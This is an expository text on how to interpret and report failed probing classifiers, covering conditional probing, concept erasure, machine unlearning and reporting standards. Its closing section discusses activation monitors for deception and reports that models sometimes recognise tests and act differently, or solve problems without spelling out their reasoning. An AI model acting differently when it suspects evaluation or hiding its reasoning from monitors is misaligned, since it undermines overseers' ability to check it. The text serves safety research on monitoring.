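Even a precise, well-trained probe can produce a false negative if the researcher subtracts a baseline's score from the probe's. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common in a text, and 90% of the words can have only one of the two tags. The other 10%, like "run", are equally likely to be either. A baseline that uses only the word's identity gets 95% right, because it tags all the unambiguous words correctly and half of the ambiguous ones. Suppose also that a representation stores the tag of each ambiguous word and nothing about the others. A probe on it gets 55% right, because its accuracy on the unambiguous words is no better than chance. Subtracting the baseline's score gives −40 points, even though the representation contains the information needed to correct the baseline's errors.

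Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, repair this by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the baseline vector and R the representation, the two calculations are

- ordinary comparison: score(R) − score(B);
- conditional probing: score(B and R together) − score(B and a vector of zeros).

In the example, a linear probe given both vectors predicts every tag correctly, so conditional probing gives 100 − 95 = +5 points. If the score is the negative cross-entropy loss, this difference estimates conditional usable information, which is how much the representation helps a probe family that already has the baseline as input.

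Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, using its input word vectors as the baseline. Earlier work had found less information about parts of speech in the second layer than in the first. The ordinary comparison gave the same ordering, with the first layer 0.20 bits above the baseline and the second 0.16 bits above it. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the ordinary comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information lost was mainly what was already available from the word itself, and that information the network had added from context lasted into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

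The untrained-network baseline in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can mislead in the same way, because a trained network that has lost some details of the input and gained others can score the same as randomly initialized copies of itself.

Conditional probing needs more data than ordinary probing, because the probe reads two vectors and has twice as many weights to learn. With a perfectly trained probe, it could never give a lower result than the ordinary comparison, since the joint probe can give the baseline zero weight. Yet for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits with conditional probing and 0.18 without. This tiny difference can only come from rounding or imperfect estimation. With only a few hundred examples, the extra weights could easily hide the signal that the method is meant to reveal, so the joint probe needs its own learning curve.

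## Claims that information is gone

Bayes' rule gives how much a failed probe should lower confidence that a property is present. Suppose that the property is equally likely to be present or absent before probing, and that the probe has a 5% false-positive rate. Among 100 representations with the property and 100 without it, a probe that detects the property 40% of the time when it is present will fail on 60 of the first group and 95 of the second. The property is then present in 60 of the 155 failures, or 39%. If the probe instead detects the property 95% of the time, it fails on only 5 of the first group, and the property is present in 5 of the 100 failures, or 5%.

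In general, if p is the initial probability of presence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability of presence after a failure is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | Chance of presence after a failure, from 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 40% | 39% | 85% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

In the first row, the probe is as likely to report the property when it is absent as when it is present, so a failure does not change the probability that the property is encoded. The detection rate accounts for every reason a probe can miss the property, whether that is the form of the code, the labels, the layer or the amount of data. Altering the representation to make the probe fail can also lower the detection rate, and several well-known claims that information had been removed relied on such failures.

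### Representations trained to defeat a probe

Adversarial removal aims to produce a representation that is useful for a task but contains no information about a sensitive attribute. The researcher trains an encoder together with two classifiers. One predicts the task label, such as the sentiment of a tweet. The other, the adversary, predicts the attribute, such as the gender of the tweet's author. Training adjusts the encoder so that the first classifier does well and the adversary does badly. Even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, this does not establish that the attribute is gone.

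Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether demographic attributes are gone from an encoder's representations once an adversary can no longer predict them. They trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it recovered attributes that the adversary could not. The adversary is a probe with an unusually hard task, because the encoder keeps changing to make the adversary's predictions worse, while a classifier trained afterwards learns from fixed representations. The adversary's failure therefore shows only that one particular classifier could not predict the attributes during training.

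*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to distrust even a well-trained adversary that performs at chance. In its example, a representation has one number for a person's profession and another for gender, and the encoder must compress them into a single number. The encoder can use profession alone or mix in some gender. Both options allow perfect prediction of profession and leave the adversary at 50% accuracy on gender. But the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training favors it, and the final classifier uses gender even though the adversary fails to predict it. In the paper's experiments on text, adversarially trained classifiers usually kept about as much of the unwanted concept as ordinary ones did.

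They also analyse a method that takes an already trained network and repeatedly trains a linear probe for the concept, then deletes the direction the probe uses. When concept and task are correlated, the probe tends to use features of both, so each deletion can also damage the task features. After enough rounds nothing may be left, in which case a probe for the concept would fail only because any probe would.

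Claims to have removed gender bias from word embeddings failed in a similar way. Word embeddings are vectors that represent words, learned from large collections of text, and they pick up the gender stereotypes in that text. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods that removed most of this bias, as the methods defined it. But the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover the gender information from those distances.

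To see how both can be true, suppose the definition measures how much closer a word lies to "she" than to "he". A method can make the two distances equal for every occupation and still leave "nurse" next to "receptionist" and far from "carpenter". Someone who knows the stereotype for a few of these words can then guess it for their neighbours. The method was tested on the same quantity it was designed to reduce, so a good result was likely whether or not the information survived.

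### Tubes and collapsed lungs

LEACE, the removal method from the 2023 paper of that name, makes the data used to fit it linearly guarded by equalising the class means. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, asked what an attacker could still learn. (They are a different group from Kaiming He and colleagues, who developed masked autoencoders.)

The main case is a hospital that wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing whether a patient has a chest tube, which would disclose past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are strongly linked. In the dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

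More data cannot resolve the conflict this link creates. Any linear score that detects collapsed lungs has some average gap Δ between images with and without one. Collapsed lungs are more common in images with a tube, and this alone would make those images score 0.88Δ − 0.11Δ = 0.77Δ higher on average. LEACE forces the average scores with and without a tube to be equal. If the gap Δ is the same in both groups, the tube images must therefore score 0.77Δ lower than other images *with the same diagnosis*. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this shift to predict the tube. The shift disappears only if Δ is zero, in which case the score no longer detects collapsed lungs. He et al. prove more generally that when task and attribute are associated, an embedding that keeps a linear task signal cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each stratum of the task.

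They tested this on the X-rays and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". For CelebA they took 85 pairs of attributes, treating one of each pair as the task and the other as sensitive, and used four image encoders. The attackers trained on different people from those used to fit LEACE, and the final test used a third group. The AUROC scores after LEACE were:

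| Probe for the sensitive attribute | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nonlinear allowed, new data, all images together | 0.863 to 0.903 | 0.804 |
| Nonlinear allowed, new data, within task strata | 0.860 to 0.900 | 0.771 |
| Linear, new data, within task strata | 0.579 (CLIP) | 0.606 |

The first row gives no evidence about whether the information is gone. A fully trained linear probe scores exactly 0.5 there by construction, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are both zero, and by Bayes' rule the score does not change the odds.

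On the faces, an MLP could read the attribute without any stratification, while a linear probe scored only 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. Most of the information LEACE left behind was therefore encoded nonlinearly. The damage specific to strata was real but small, and it grew as the association between the two attributes got stronger.

The X-rays better illustrate how an audit can mislead. The score of 0.804 suggests a leak, but the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so an auditor who used that as the baseline would conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing extra. Within strata, where the diagnosis can't help, the attacker reached 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues had set as the upper limit of noise. Subtracting the baseline would have hidden this signal, as it did for parts of speech in ELMo.

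To separate the linear leak from sampling error, He and colleagues also fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that would be shared. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two strata. A modified LEACE that equalises the means inside each stratum reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. These effects are small, and one stratum has only 34 images per test fold that show a tube but no collapsed lung. A different removal method, which subtracts the overall difference between the tube and no-tube averages, raised the nonlinear attacker's score within strata by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the untouched embeddings.

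### Residual knowledge after unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data, with less computation than retraining it. Researchers usually test this by checking the network's output. A method passes if the network no longer recognises the forgotten class but still recognises the others.

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to one class in networks trained on seven datasets, six of images and one of text. They then trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer to separate the forgotten class from the rest. Their baseline was a network retrained from scratch without that class, which matters because a probe can score above chance even on the retrained network. For example, a network retrained without COVID-19 images has still learned to tell other lung X-rays apart,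 and the features it uses for that also separate the COVID-19 images.

| COVID-19 X-rays | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 92.8% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 91.8% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Boundary unlearning | 0.0% | 77.9% | 94.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| A few-shot method from 2026 | 0.0% | 34.3% | 69.9% |

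Boundary unlearning, which moves the network's decision boundary away from the forgotten class, passes the output test perfectly. But the probe's accuracy is about 15 points higher than on the retrained network and close to its accuracy on the fine-tuned one, which had forgotten almost nothing. Training for longer didn't help on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, twenty rounds shrank the gap with the retrained network to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the remaining classes was then 21.8%, compared with 89.7% for the retrained network.

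The last row of the table shows why a low probe score should be read alongside the network's accuracy on the other classes. That network has lost most of its ability to recognise them, so the method probably damaged the whole representation instead of removing one class from it. The probe score alone might suggest thorough forgetting, because the probe does worse on this network than on the retrained one. UNSIR is harder to judge because its probe score is about right, but some of that may also be due to general damage.

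Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise for randomly chosen individual images, and the probes scored about 50% for every method. This is weak evidence that information about those images is gone, because the probes also scored about 50% on the retrained network and after fine-tuning, which had left the class-level representations almost unchanged. Most likely, a linear probe on this layer cannot detect which individual images a network was trained on, whether or not the network has unlearned them. The original network, before any unlearning, would be a useful positive control. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear probes are insufficient for checking individual samples.

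### Spatial relations in CLIP

A failed probe can be more informative on an ordinary network than on one trained to defeat probes. Three studies from 2026 claim that a network, or one part of it, has lost information, and their designs differ considerably in which other explanations they can rule out.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, which summarises a caption in the vector at its final token. They generated captions of up to five sentences from annotated photographs and then changed one spatial relation, for instance "on" to "beneath". A linear probe learned to name the relation from the original captions, with 16 to choose from, and then had to name the new one in the edited captions. They did the same for colours. The scores are percentage points above chance:

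| What the probe reads | Spatial relation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | 7.0 | 31.2 |
| Average of all tokens | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| Tokens of the edited word | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Word counts, with no network | 37.2 | 33.2 |

This is a fairly strong design. Colour works as a positive control, since the same probe on the same token recovers nearly everything about colour that word counts supply. The tokens of the edited word show that the encoder registered which relation it was given, though Garg and Shani note that this shows only that the word is identifiable, not that the encoder represents who stands where. An MLP on the final token scored 8.6, against 6.6 for the linear probe on the same split, so there is no sign of a simple nonlinear code. Wider versions of CLIP did no better.

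"Lost" is still too strong, because the final vectors for the original and edited captions did differ, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. At length 1, the vectors would be roughly 0.13 apart, compared with 0.34 for a change of colour. CLIP's text encoder also lets each token draw only on earlier ones, like the networks in the invertibility theorem, which makes it unlikely that two different captions would produce exactly the same vector. The relation is hard to read from the vectors, but how hard is still an open question.

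The task is part of the difficulty, because a caption with five sentences may contain five relations and the probe must identify the one the researchers edited. Even word counts, which preserve every relation word, score only 37.2. With one sentence per caption, word counts reach the maximum of 93.8, the average of all tokens reaches 70.2, and the final token rises to 48.7, which means a probe on it identifies the relation more than half the time. The final token then keeps 52% of what word counts provide about the relation, up from 18% with five sentences on the same split of the data, and 98% of what they provide about colour. Packing five relations into one vector therefore accounts for only part of the loss.

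The relation probe may also have failed because it had too little data. It had about 1,200 training captions for 16 classes and vectors of 512 numbers, and Garg and Shani report no learning curve. The colour control had about 1,900 captions, fewer classes and a larger signal, so it can't show whether more examples would help with relations.

They also merged near-synonyms such as "above" and "over", which raised the final token's score to 22.7. A probe that always predicted the merged group of "below", "beneath" and "under" would have scored about 29, because that group made up 90 of the 242 new relations in the test set. The increase therefore doesn't show that merging partly solved a labelling problem.

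### Knowledge in a three-valued network

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted a 752-million-parameter language model so that every weight in its linear layers took one of three values. They then trained it further on 72.4 million tokens to recover lost performance. They trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the correct letter on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. The probe was right on 43.76% of 14,042 test questions for the original model and 26.19% for the converted one. They infer that specialist knowledge is substantially absent from the converted model, not just hidden by a faulty output.

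The worry about a faulty output was reasonable, because the converted model had answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions before a round of fine-tuning. If the right letter had been linearly encoded in the final layer, and only the step from there to the output had broken, the probe should have found it. The teacher is a good positive control, since the same probe, trained on the same questions and applied to the teacher, came within a point of the teacher's own score of 44.72%.

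The other positive control is weaker. Malik and colleagues planted a linear signal in artificial representations, and the probe recovered it with 100% accuracy. This shows that the code works, but because the signal was so strong, it doesn't show how weak a signal the probe could detect. Planting signals of different strengths in the converted model's own activations would have shown that.

The probe's 26.19% is also not clearly above what a constant guess would score. The model that nearly always answered "A" scored 22.97%, so "A" must be correct about 23% of the time. The other three letters then average 25.7%, and always choosing the most common of them would score at least that. With this many questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the result is consistent with the probe having found nothing.

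The lack of a readable letter is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. To produce the right letter, a model has to recall the fact, compare it with four options and attach the result to a label, and the conversion could have broken any of these steps. When Malik and colleagues instead scored models by how likely they found the text of each answer, the teacher got 27.0% on MMLU and the converted model 27.3%, so by that measure the teacher had no advantage to lose. On SciQ, a set of easier science questions, the converted model scored 54.7% against the teacher's 66.0%, so a good deal of factual knowledge survived. The probe also read only one layer. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tested only one amount of recovery training, they cannot separate what the conversion destroyed from what more training would have restored.

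### An error rate that is too high

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that call almost every logical inference valid, including plainly contradictory ones. They trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was right, and reported late-layer error rates of 86.1% for a Llama model and 86.3% for a Gemma model. An MLP had an error rate of 83.4% for Llama, which they say rules out nonlinear recoverability.

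This task has only two classes, right and wrong, so reversing the answers of a probe with 86.1% error makes it 86.1% accurate. If the classes are balanced and the errors fall evenly on both, the probe's output carries about 0.42 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1.

This can happen because Yuan and Vlachos trained the probe on early layers, where the error for Llama was 0.75%, and tested it on late ones. The result shows that the direction learned on early layers points the wrong way on late ones, much as truth probes reversed on negated sentences. They describe the pattern as systematic anticorrelation and a shift in decodability. That reading is sound, but it doesn't fit the claim that the MLP rules anything out. Testing whether the information is lost would require training a probe on late layers and testing it on new examples from the same layers.

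Very uneven classes could produce the same error rate without any information, since a constant guess is wrong 86% of the time if 86% of cases belong to the other class. The Llama model was right on 53% to 70% of items, depending on the size of the dataset, so the imbalance would have to be specific to the probe's own data. There are two other reasons for caution. According to an appendix, the MLP was trained on the late layers, which would make its result stranger, because such training should have corrected a reversed sign. For a DeepSeek model, the reported error in the *early* layers is 97.3%, which is hard to explain without a fault in the labels or the split.

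None of this affects the paper's main finding, which is about steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour). A vector that seemed to repair the logical failure cut accuracy on valid inferences from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it only pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". The probe result is secondary in the paper, but it is the weakest of the three as evidence of lost information, and may well be evidence that the information is still there.

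### Is repeated failure strong evidence?

Philosophers discuss what failed probes prove because the answer bears on whether language models have representations at all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a probe to a child following clues in a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow them, so can an adult, but the child's failure doesn't show that the adult would fail too. Yetman therefore considers a single failed probe "poor evidence" that information is absent.

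Yetman is more confident about repeated failure. If all attempted probes fail, that is "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information is absent, where "defeasible" means later evidence could overturn it. The network is then probably relying on something cruder, such as a lookup table of memorised responses. A position like this is useful because, if a critic can always answer a failure by imagining a cleverer probe, no claim of absence could gain support, and the hypothesis that a network represents something could never be disconfirmed.

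The strength of the evidence depends on why the probes failed. Suppose five probes each detect the property 40% of the time when it is present and have a false-positive rate of 5%. If their failures are independent, each failure multiplies the odds of presence by 0.60/0.95, so five failures reduce the chance of presence from 50% to 9%. But if all five probes read the same averaged vector, and averaging has cancelled the signal, their failures share a cause. In the extreme case where the probes always succeed or fail together, five failures provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of presence falls only to 39%.

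Shared faults also limit how much evidence repeated failures can provide. Suppose we again start from even odds that the property is present, and there is a 20% chance that, if present, it is stored in a layer that none of the probes read. Then even an endless series of failures leaves at least a 17% chance that it is present. Only a probe on another layer can lower that figure.

Another difficulty is that Yetman takes information to mean mutual information greater than zero. When the prompt determines a property, the invertibility theorem makes it all but certain in advance that a transformer's last-token vector carries information about that property in this sense, so no number of failed probes can be strong evidence that it doesn't. The claim is much more plausible for usable information. Yetman has a separate condition for this, which is that the system itself must be able to exploit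 the information, and failed probes bear on that condition more directly.

A model's behaviour can outweigh any number of failed probes. The best available probe failed on the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, yet the model added numbers almost without error and had no other source for their values. Someone following Yetman's rule would have had to invoke its "defeasible" clause immediately.

The reversals are not a fair sample for estimating how often claims of absence are wrong. A reversal usually makes a more memorable paper than a second failure to find something, and in the removal studies someone had optimised the representation to make the probes fail. The reversals do suggest that the variety of the probes matters more than their number. Yetman reports that Harding recommends trying the smallest and most successful probes from each of several model families. That would have found the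 board in Othello-GPT, which an MLP could read with the original labels, but not the identity of a face in macaque brain scans, where the signal was lost before any probe was applied.

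## How to report a failed probe

After the same failed experiment, one researcher might write "this probe scored 51%" and another might write "the network does not represent this property". The second claim needs far more evidence, and a good report makes clear how much of that evidence the researcher has.

### A ladder of claims

The claims a researcher might make after a failure, from weakest to strongest, are:

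| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| This probe failed. | A held-out score with its interval, a baseline and a threshold for success |
| No probe in this family succeeds on this representation. | Also sound training, and either a learning curve that has levelled off or planted signals that the same pipeline detects |
| The property is not readable in this way anywhere tested. | The same evidence for every layer, position and summary, with a full list of them |
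| The property is absent. | A reason why the representation cannot contain it |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes rules of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. Under these rules, a negative result can be reported only as "not established". In that setting, a failed test concerns one intervention, at one site and one strength, with one outcome measure. A failed probe likewise covers only one representation, one set of labels, one probe family and one training set.

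A claim about a whole probe family should include a number, as in "No linear probe on this vector is more than 60% accurate." Data can support that claim but not "No linear probe beats chance," because any difference between the class means, however small, gives some linear probe an advantage.

"Anywhere tested" covers only the layers and tokens the researcher probed. For example, testing every fourth layer at the last token leaves three quarters of the layers and all other tokens untested. "In this way" limits the claim to the labels and probe families used.

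To claim that a property is absent, a researcher usually needs an argument about how the representation was produced. For example, an average of word vectors can't encode word order, because the average is the same in any order. Without such an argument, a researcher can say at most that the network probably has no usable form of the property. Failures by very different probes support this weaker claim, as does the model's failure at tasks that need the property. Vicidomini recommends checking the model's behaviour before probing. In an informal test on a few prompts, a small model could not complete syllogisms about made-up objects such as "groks" and "blarns". Probing it for the truth of the syllogisms' conclusions would have produced noise, which a researcher could mistake for a complicated encoding.

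### What the report must contain

A report should state the five choices behind the score, from the representation to the baseline, and four further items that a reader needs in order to judge a failure:

- *Representation.* The report should give the model version, the layer, the token, any averaging and the exact form of the input. Even punctuation can matter. Vicidomini's statements ended with a full stop, so the last token was the same in true and false versions. Without it, the last token was the word that made the statement true or false, and the average AUROC before the first layer rose from 0.500 to 0.534.
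- *Label basis.* This means the categories, where the labels came from, their estimated error rate and any context variable that might reverse them.
- *Probe family and tuning.* The report should list every penalty, size and random seed tried. Ferreira and colleagues recommend comparing results over a range of probe complexities.
- *Sample sizes.* Training, validation and test sets need separate counts of independent cases. Fifty answers to the same prompt are not fifty independent cases.
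- *Baseline.* It helps to add the opposite comparison, which Belinkov calls a "skyline", such as a model trained to predict the property directly from the input. If that model fails too, the input may not determine the labels.
- *Interval.* The score needs a 95% confidence interval.
- *Positive control.* The report should name the property used and give the pipeline's score on it.
- *Smallest detectable effect.* This is the weakest signal that the experiment would usually have found.
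- *Untested alternatives.* These are the layers, labels, families and sample sizes that might still reveal the property.

Even when a positive control passes, the smallest detectable effect still needs to be reported. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological study in which all the positive controls passed and the main result was a clean null. A later calculation showed that, with 30 trials per person, the individual-level analysis could not have detected any plausible effect. The paper recommends basing this calculation on the variation in the actual measurements, because using a nominal effect size can misjudge the required sample size tenfold.

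*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tested whether descriptors of a network in training carry information about the network's response that conventional measurements miss. After finding none, it measured the sensitivity of its analysis by adding a known signal to the descriptors at five strengths and rerunning the whole analysis each time. On a common scale, detection required a signal of 0.710, and the corresponding component in the real descriptors was 0.092. A signal of the kind added is therefore either absent from the real descriptors or much too weak for this experiment to detect.

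### A specimen report

The following report is a specimen. The model, the shop and all the numbers are invented.

> A linear probe did not predict whether a message to an online shop came from a new or a returning customer. Its accuracy was 51.2% (95% interval 49.0% to 53.4%), and the threshold for success, set in advance, was a score significantly above 50%. The probe used the residual stream of Model M after layer 16 of 32, at the last token of the message (4,096 numbers). We chose the layer and token before the experiment. The labels came from order records, with half the messages in each class, and a manual check of 200 labels found three errors. The probe was a logistic regression, and we chose the best of seven penalties on validation data. We used 4,000 training, 1,000 validation and 2,000 test messages, one per customer. For comparison, guessing gives 50% accuracy, a classifier that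 used only word counts reached 57.5%, and a language model fine-tuned on the full messages reached 71%. As a positive control, we used the same pipeline to separate complaints from other messages in the same data, and its accuracy was 93%. To estimate the smallest detectable effect, we planted signals in the data. The pipeline detected a planted signal in 88 of 100 runs when the best linear probe could read it with 62% accuracy, and in 8 of 100 when the best could reach only 55%. We did not test other layers and tokens, nonlinear probes, finer labels such as the number of earlier orders, or larger training sets. At this layer and token, Model M probably has no linear signal that would identify returning customers with 62% accuracy or more. A weaker signal may exist, and so may a signal elsewhere or in another form.

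The claim uses 62% rather than the interval's upper end of 53.4% because the interval describes only the one probe trained on the 4,000 messages. The 62% comes from the planted signals, which show how much better another linear probe could do before the pipeline would usually have detected the signal.

The two baseline classifiers matter too. Word counts alone reach 57.5%, so the messages contain clues about customer history, and unpredictable labels cannot explain the probe's failure. Without these baselines, a reader could reasonably suspect that the messages don't reveal whether a customer is new or returning.

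### Two published sentences, rewritten

In a study of truth directions, Vicidomini places each activation vector on a plane and tests whether its angle, or phase, helps distinguish true statements from false ones. Vicidomini concludes that the phase "is empty", since ranking statements by angle gave an AUROC of 0.504 on one dataset, 0.584 on another and 0.556 on a mixture of the two.

An angle is a poor quantity to rank by, because it wraps around. If true statements lie near 0° and false ones near 180°, small deviations will put some false statements at 179° and others at −179°. A ranking then places false statements at both ends and true ones in the middle, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 even though the angle separates the classes perfectly. In the same study, a score based on angular deviation reached 0.771 on the first dataset. Vicidomini explains that this score only restates which side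 of the plane a vector is on, something its position along the main axis already shows. That is a claim about added information, and the study has a better test of it, a probe that uses both coordinates of the plane. The sentence could read:

> At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the second coordinate raised the AUROC on CounterFact statements from 0.792 to only 0.795, so the coordinate gave this probe almost no further information.

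The other sentence has the same form, though it does not come from a probe. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One explanation predicts a "flat" direction, along which the model can change with hardly any increase in its original loss. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, an exponent of 2, while along a flat direction the exponent is higher. Nadaf measured exponents between 2.000 and 2.002 and wrote, "There is no flat direction in either channel."

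This claim has better support than most, because the same method returned 4.00 on a planted flat direction and so would have recognised one. The wording still covers directions that nobody measured. A version limited to the experiment is hardly longer:

> None of the measured directions was flat. Their exponents ranged from 2.000 to 2.002, and the same method returned 4.00 on a planted flat direction.

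### Searching until something works

A researcher who worries about false failures will try more layers, labels and probe families, which creates a risk of false successes. Ferreira and colleagues give the number of probes as the product of the numbers of representations, tasks, probe types and settings. With 29 layers, three token positions, two sets of labels and four probe types, that is 696 probes. If the activations contain nothing relevant and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 35 probes will look successful.

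Vicidomini measured how high an AUROC a search over layers can reach by chance. On 45 pairs of true and false statements, the best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs. Vicidomini then swapped "true" and "false" at random within each pair, which makes the labels meaningless, and repeated the whole procedure, including the layer search. Over 200 repetitions, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. No repetition reached 0.938, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

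The search alone produces the average of 0.588. For one layer chosen in advance, meaningless labels would average 0.5, and the usual formula gives a 95th percentile of about 0.60. A best score of 0.64 from a search of 29 layers would therefore pass the single-layer test, even though more than one in twenty searches with meaningless labels do at least as well. Held-out data does not prevent this if the researcher uses the held-out scores to choose the layer.

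The permutation test must repeat every choice that depended on the scores. If the researcher also chose among labels and probe families, the 95th percentile for the full search would be higher than 0.664. The shuffling should also preserve the structure of the data. Vicidomini swapped labels only within pairs, and a researcher comparing two sets of labels should shuffle both identically to keep them related. A simple correction, such as dividing the 5% threshold by 696, is valid but usually too strict, because neighbouring layers give similar results and the 696 tests are therefore not independent.

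Held-out confirmation is simpler. The researcher tests the selected probe once, on data reserved before the search began, so the ordinary threshold applies. Reserving data leaves less for the search. The reserved data can be used only once, because if the researcher sees a disappointing score, adjusts the probe and tries again, that data has become part of the search.

Fixing the search in advance means writing down the layers, labels, probe families, penalties and success threshold before looking at any scores, ideally in a dated public document. This stops a researcher from adding options until one works or leaving the unsuccessful ones out of the report. It also makes failed predictions visible. Vicidomini, for example, predicted in advance that similarities between models' truth directions came from training on the outputs of a shared teacher model, and reports that two models trained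 without a teacher ranked above the models that had one. The results still need correction for the number of probes tried, because fixing the list beforehand doesn't make a search over 696 probes any less likely to produce a high score by chance.

Correcting for a search makes false failures more likely, because raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.66 will exclude some real but weak signals. A search that finds nothing therefore needs its own estimate of the smallest detectable effect. The researcher can get one by planting a signal at one layer and running the complete search, including the correction.

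### "The probe found no deception"

Developers increasingly rely on activations to check what a model does not write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more, which Lindsey gives as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. If an activation monitor finds nothing, readers of a safety report may take that as evidence that the model is honest.

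How reassuring an empty result is depends on the detection rate. Suppose a probe reads N transcripts and flags none, a share s of them is deceptive, and the probe detects a fraction d of the deceptive ones. The chance of no flags is about e^(−Nsd), which falls to 5% when Nsd is 3. The 95% upper limit on the deceptive share is therefore

s = 3 / (N × d)

For 10,000 transcripts, this gives an upper limit of 0.03% if the probe detects 90% of deception and 0.3% if it detects 10%. If nobody knows the detection rate, the result sets no upper limit.

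Measuring the detection rate takes examples of real deception with reliable labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have them. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three problems with existing examples:

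- *Reflexes.* A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be producing a learned response to the name, with no aim of misleading her.
- *Role-play.* One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction.
- *Changed beliefs.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Calling its answers lies assumes that it still "believed" it was Gemini.

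Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient. One is to label a transcript as deceptive when the model's written reasoning reveals the plan. But this labels every unwritten deception as honest, and developers most need a probe for those cases. Another is to train a model to hold a false belief and lie about it, but then researchers have to verify that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception. They do not claim that detectors will fail on it. This means that the positive control on the reporting list is missing for strategic deception.

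Deception may have no consistent internal sign. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but each move may result from a general search over possible moves, with no component that represents "discovered attack". If deception arises in a similar way, the cases used to train a probe may share no internal feature with other cases.

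Some developers word their own results carefully. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports scores from 1 to 10 for transcripts, assigned after an investigator has examined the model's activations. A score of 1 means that a state is "absent from the readouts", which does not establish that it is absent from the model. Scores of 2 to 5 mean weak evidence, or a state with no connection to the model's actions. From 6 upwards, the readouts link the state to a specific choice. The card reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and acted accordingly. The other 57% were not necessarily free of it, because they include every transcript that scored 2 to 5. Lindsey also cautions that the tools that translate activations into text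 are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Positive findings are easier to check than an empty readout because they give researchers something specific to follow up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool's output indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

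To support a claim of absence, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four arguments, which is better than relying on a single negative result. It rates severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown as "very unlikely", although each argument is weaker on its own. One is the assessment of the model's alignment, which by itself supports only "unlikely". The others draw on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and the training of the models in question. Combining the arguments is reasonable to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

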